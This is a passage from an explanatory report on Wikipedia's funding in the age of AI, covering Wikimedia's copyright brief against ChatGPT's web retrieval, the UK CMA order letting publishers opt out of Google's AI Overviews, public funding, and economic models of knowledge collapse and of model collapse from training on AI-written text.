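The Google target is modest, because the Foundation could meet it even if the decline continued at its recent average rate of about 8% a year (22% over three years). The donation target would do more to protect the Foundation's income, because a recurring donor is worth as much whether they visit through Google, through an app or not at all that month.

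### Credit and links in AI answers

The Foundation has released a framework that shows companies how to credit Wikipedia, and plans to measure how many readers arrive from sites that use it. The framework is voluntary, but a court ruling might give companies a reason to follow it.

On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to accept a brief in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the Foundation thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

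Wikipedia's licence only imposes conditions on copying that would otherwise need permission. If retrieval is fair use, a chatbot can reproduce a Wikipedia passage without following the licence. If it isn't, the company has to credit Wikipedia and keep the material under the same licence. The second condition could be hard to meet when an answer mixes Wikipedia with a newspaper's text, which the company has no right to license.

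The Foundation also argues that merely copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law. This fits its support for open knowledge, but it means giving up copyright as a way to restrict crawlers, so the Foundation would have to rely on limits at its own servers.

Judge Stein may not accept the brief, or may accept it and disagree with it. Even a complete victory might not apply to a chatbot that restates an article's facts in different words.

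Visible credit might remind readers that Wikipedia exists, but it would probably bring in few donors directly, since people rarely click the links inside AI Overviews. An AI company could do more by showing Wikipedia's donation request with the answer, but it would have little reason to unless a contract required it.

### Opting out of AI Overviews

Publishers have objected that Google's AI Overviews take their material and their visitors. A group of publishers and advertisers complained to regulators in the UK and the EU in July 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control*. On June 3, 2026, the CMA, the UK's competition authority, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, a step the CMA described as a world first.

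The order, in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to give publishers effective controls and to explain clearly how it uses their content. The order covers AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. After publishers commented on a draft, the CMA extended the opt-out to fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular purpose. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* adds that when Google uses a publisher's content, it must show clear credit and an easily visible link, and must tell publishers how people engage with that content.

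The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule seems to cover Wikipedia too.

The UK regulator's order applies only to Google's search services in the UK. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google would need nine months, until about March 2027, to offer control over individual pages. Removing content that was already in a model before its publisher opted out is not feasible.

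A more basic problem is that Google can still show an AI Overview after a website opts out, using other sources. If Wikipedia opted out and someone searched for the year of the Haymarket bombing, Google could take the date from a museum or a newspaper. The reader would be just as satisfied, and Wikipedia would lose its link in the Overview as well as the visit.

An opt-out should be more useful to a newspaper with an exclusive story than to Wikipedia, because Google can't get the newspaper's facts elsewhere until others report them. Wikipedia's rules require its facts to come from sources that are already published. Its licence also lets other websites copy its articles, and those sites could leave their copies open to Google.

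If many large publishers opted out together, AI Overviews might become worse or less common. But each publisher would gain by staying in while the others left, so an agreement to opt out would be hard to keep. Opting out would also fit poorly with Wikipedia's aim of spreading knowledge as widely as possible.

The requirement to share data may be more useful to Wikipedia than the opt-out. If Google has to report how people engage with Wikipedia's content in AI answers, the Foundation could use the numbers when it negotiates with Google over Enterprise.

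### Public funding

In their paper for Wikimedia's Swiss association, Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that closing access would abandon the purpose of a commons, while simply staying open would leave all the power with AI companies. They want Wikimedia to bargain with those companies for something in return and to help build alternatives. In their plan, by 2030 Wikimedia would run AI services with developers of "public AI", models that serve the public interest rather than a company's.

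The case against relying on goodwill is strong. Google gave the Wikimedia Foundation more than $10 million before becoming a Wikimedia Enterprise customer, but it could have stopped these gifts at any time. The search traffic Google sent to Wikipedia was worth far more, and no agreement protected that either.

Governments or other public funders would probably have to pay for much of a public assistant, since training and running large models is expensive. They would also have to keep paying after launch, because an assistant that worked less well than ChatGPT or Gemini would attract few users and so do little for Wikipedia's visibility, even if it credited Wikipedia fairly.

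Public money would bring political risks as well. The New York Times reports that repressive governments have sent Wikipedia editors to penal colonies, and that figures on the American right have questioned the Foundation's nonprofit status. A government that paid for much of Wikipedia's budget could threaten to withdraw the money when it disliked an article. The Foundation could limit this risk by capping public funding, as it does Enterprise revenue, or by taking money from several countries, but it would then still need small donors for most of its budget.

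## Models of AI systems that depend on human contributions

AI companies built their products partly from volunteers' writing, and those products now give people less reason to contribute. If AI systems keep needing new material, they could eventually get worse too, leaving the public without good chatbots or good forums. ChatGPT is only four years old, so no one has been able to observe this outcome yet, and researchers have used mathematical models to study it. The results depend on the models' assumptions, which are the subject of most of the disagreement.

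### A chatbot and a forum

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models one chatbot company, one forum, and a population of users who choose between them in every round. The company earns money from each user, pays a running cost, and pays extra whenever it retrains the chatbot. The forum makes no decisions, and it is more useful when more people use it.

In the model, the chatbot's quality depends only on the time since its last training. It is highest right after training and falls as the chatbot's knowledge goes out of date, for instance when programmers release new software packages. Retraining restores it completely, even if almost nobody has posted on the forum in the meantime. This assumption favors the chatbot, because a forum as quiet as Stack Overflow has become would provide little new training data.

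Users compare what the two services were worth in the previous round. If the chatbot was worth $A$ and the forum $F$, the share of people who choose the chatbot next is

$$\frac{e^{\beta A}}{e^{\beta A} + e^{\beta F}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly people respond to the difference. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they all pick whichever was better.

In the main example, $\beta$ is 1 and everyone starts on the chatbot. It is worth 3 when freshly trained and loses half its value every round. The forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it, 0.4 if 40% do, and so on. If the company never retrains, the figures work out as follows:

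| Round | Share using the chatbot | Value of chatbot | Value of forum | Users' average gain | Total so far | Total with only a forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
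| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

By round 7, users have gained less in total than they would have without the chatbot. By round 20, their total gain is about 12, compared with 20 without it.

Some of this harm arises because the rule for choosing keeps about a third of people on a chatbot that is worth almost nothing. But the outcome is even worse if people always pick the better service. Everyone uses the chatbot in round 1, so the forum is empty and worth nothing, and even a badly outdated chatbot is worth slightly more. Nobody goes back, and users' total gain never reaches 6. They would each get 1 per round if they all returned together, but no one gains by returning alone. The paradox in the title is a similar result about traffic, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

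The company's self-interest sometimes prevents this. In the version with the table, an outdated chatbot loses customers, so the most profitable plan is to retrain in 7 of the 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with a forum alone. When people always pick the better service, nobody leaves, so retraining would cost money without increasing revenue.

Taitler and Ben-Porat model only one chatbot company. In reality, a rival with newer training data could take its customers, and chatbots can also look things up on the web, so a company that never updates its product seems unlikely. More plausibly, companies keep updating but find less and less new material, a possibility the model leaves out.

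### How shared knowledge could run down

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts with the people who produce knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about her patient. When she works through a hard case, she learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. Her reward comes from treating the patient, so if an AI system makes the diagnosis for her, she has less reason to work through the case, and doctors as a whole learn less.

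The model measures shared knowledge by its precision, $X$. If $C$ is what everyone together contributes in a period, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + C_t} + \Sigma^2$$

The last term, $\Sigma^2$, is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. In an invented example, $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1 and the stock is 5. Contributions of 5 per period keep the stock at 5, since 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI permanently halves contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to about 3.9 and stays there.

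That is a loss of 22%, far from a collapse. For a collapse, contributions would have to keep shrinking. This can happen because people gain less from making an effort when they have less general knowledge. For example, a doctor who knows little about diseases gains little from examining a patient closely.

Whether the decline is self-reinforcing depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward drops. When the stock is already small, halving it reduces the contributions needed to maintain it to about a quarter and lowers the reward for effort by about 29%. If effort falls 2% for each 1% drop in the reward (an elasticity of 2), it falls to a half, which is more than enough to maintain the smaller stock, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity above 4, effort falls below the level needed and the stock keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 6, for example, effort falls to an eighth.

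Above an elasticity of 4, there is a tipping point in AI accuracy. Up to that point, a society that starts with enough shared knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Beyond it, every society ends up with none. Below an elasticity of 4, there is no tipping point, but shared knowledge still shrinks toward zero as AI gets more accurate.

An elasticity of 4 is large, since it means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for it fell by 10%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure this elasticity, and that it probably varies between occupations. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well.

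The model also fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. If the world doesn't change, $\Sigma^2$ is zero and the stock can never fall. An article about the Haymarket trial, which ended in 1886, could remain useful through a long shortage of volunteers, although it would miss new research. Advice on a programming library, however, can be useless after two years.

Contributions in the model are also a by-product of solving one's own problem. This fits people who ask questions on Stack Overflow fairly well, but someone who corrects an encyclopedia article usually has no such problem. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their results hold if people can partly separate contributing from solving their own problems, but not if they can separate the two completely. Wikipedia's volunteers seem closer to complete separation, which may be one reason editing there has held up better than activity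 on Stack Overflow.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each generation with an identical one, with no overlap between them, and argues that including overlap would change the results on stability. The shared stock already passes from one generation to the next, so for overlap to change the results, older people would have to contribute something more, such as teaching that doesn't depend on the reward. That seems realistic, and it would at least slow a decline.

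The model is hard to test against what has happened so far. Stack Overflow's collapse looks like the predicted fall in contributions, but Kallel and El Louadi note that some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. They also expect AI's advice to get worse where shared knowledge has run down, and consider this the riskiest prediction. (In the equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed, and its advice becomes useless because people lack the background to apply it.) The opposite has happened in programming, where AI has become far better while Stack Overflow emptied. But programming may be a special case, because running code shows whether it works.

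In the model, AI makes people better off when it is moderately accurate but worse off when it is very accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a legal cap on accuracy, preceded by a temporary ban if shared knowledge has already fallen too far. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company wants to weaken its own product and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit. They prefer Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy, which is to improve the ways people pool what they learn, Wikipedia among them. Better pooling always helps in the model.

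### Training on AI-written text

A separate worry is that AI models get worse when they are trained on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model first loses information about rare things, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

Rare subjects can disappear by chance when models are trained on text written by other models. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 is about a particular village, and that a perfect model writes 1,000 new sentences in the same proportions. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the village. If none does, a model trained only on the new sentences will contain no information about the village, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

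In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for nine generations. The later models predicted real text clearly worse. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The damage was minor when each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text.

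*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new AI text to all the earlier data. The language models got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated. Accumulation is the more realistic case, because nobody deletes the old data in practice.

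A simpler mathematical model shows why. If each generation's data replace the previous data, each generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and generation *i* adds only $1/i^2$ units. Ten generations then add about 1.55 units, and the total never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are.

These experiments were small, and the "real" data for the language models were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Even with accumulation, an image model trained on faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that models trained on a growing pile of AI text can end up worse than models trained on real data alone.

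*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a much more pessimistic proof, in which as little as 0.1% of AI-made data can stop a model from improving. This is compatible with the finding that error levels off, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and two teams that had looked at the same chart and disagreed about whether it showed one. They expect no catastrophe, but they do expect models to lose some rare material, often at the expense of minority groups. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so this is not an independent verdict on it.)

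*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who share a job. In one example, a person who does their part by hand gives up 2 units of payoff, and both partners receive 2.25. A person who uses AI gives up only 1.5, and both partners at first still receive 2.25, but the quality of AI drops as more people use it. Once half of them do, AI work brings each partner only 1.75, and nobody gains by switching to or from AI. The average net gain is then 2.25 per person, compared with 2.5 before AI existed. If quality didn't drop, everyone would use AI and gain 3. The harm therefore depends entirely on the assumption that wider use makes AI worse, and the accumulation experiments suggest that this effect is weaker than it would have to be to cause the harm, at least for common subjects.

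The old copies of Wikipedia that AI companies already have therefore protect them fairly well against model collapse. But a copy from 2022 doesn't cover what has changed since, so the companies still need somebody to record it.

### Where AI can add knowledge by itself

New knowledge doesn't always have to come from a person. AI systems now prove new theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line, and a correct proof adds to mathematics even if no volunteer was involved. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a program can verify the result, and cite games, the search for faster algorithms and formal proofs. AI systems also run experiments, where measurement replaces the proof checker but takes more time and money.

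In an extension of the model, AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of shared knowledge in every period. The stock then never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. With the invented numbers used earlier, if people contributed nothing and AI contributed 2.5, the stock would settle at 3.9. If AI contributed 10, it would settle at about 6.2, which is higher than the original 5.

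Assuming that AI contributes a fixed amount to shared knowledge seems too pessimistic, because an AI system that gives better advice can probably also discover more. In Kallel and El Louadi's model, AI's contribution grows with its ability, so better AI may increase shared knowledge even while people contribute less. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI may also help people contribute more with the same effort, for instance by turning a programmer's private fix into public documentation. In mathematics and parts of science, the case for expecting a collapse now looks weak, provided companies publish what their systems find.

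Local events are much harder for AI systems to cover. If a town council votes to close a school, an AI system can summarise a recording of the meeting, but more computing power won't help if nobody recorded it. Wikipedia's volunteers often can't cover it either, because their rules require a published source, so both Wikipedia and AI systems depend on local reporters.

Some claims about disputed history can be checked against records. An AI system could read the whole Haymarket trial record in minutes and compare it with the claim that the prosecution offered no evidence, a job that took Timothy Messer-Kruse years. But no program can verify whether the trial was fair by the standards of 1886, and an AI system trained to agree with most historians would have the same trouble handling a lone dissenter as Wikipedia's editors did.

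Minority languages may be the worst case because few people can check what an AI system writes, as with Greenlandic Wikipedia. These languages also have little old text to dilute the mistakes, and their material is the rare kind that models tend to lose. Better text, such as the Greenlandic newspaper's archive, has to come from people.

A related model suggests that one large AI system may serve such subjects badly even when local people do contribute. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems, each trained on local or topical data, with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject, though learning could improve on all the others.

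### Whether AI companies would pay for upkeep

If AI companies need people to keep recording what changes, they have a reason to pay for that work. But a free reference helps all of them, whoever pays. Suppose keeping one up to date costs $10 million a year and is worth $4 million a year to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but none of them would pay the whole cost alone. A dominant company that gained $12 million would pay it. Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't solve this problem, because its customers' competitors can still copy the text for free.

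A company can avoid sharing the benefit by paying experts to write material that only it may use. This would keep its chatbot up to date, and in Taitler and Ben-Porat's model users would be fine as long as the company kept doing this. But the company would own the new knowledge, and no one else could correct or build on it.

Cooperation without payment might also work. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which an AI company suggests questions that its model struggles with, and a forum decides which to publish. In simulations with data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, the two sides wanted different questions, because those that would teach the model most were often not those that attract the most views, but both sides still gained substantially. The answers would be public, which is an advantage over hiring experts privately, but volunteers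 would have to be willing to write them. The sabotage that followed Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI suggests that some would refuse to answer an AI company's questions for free.
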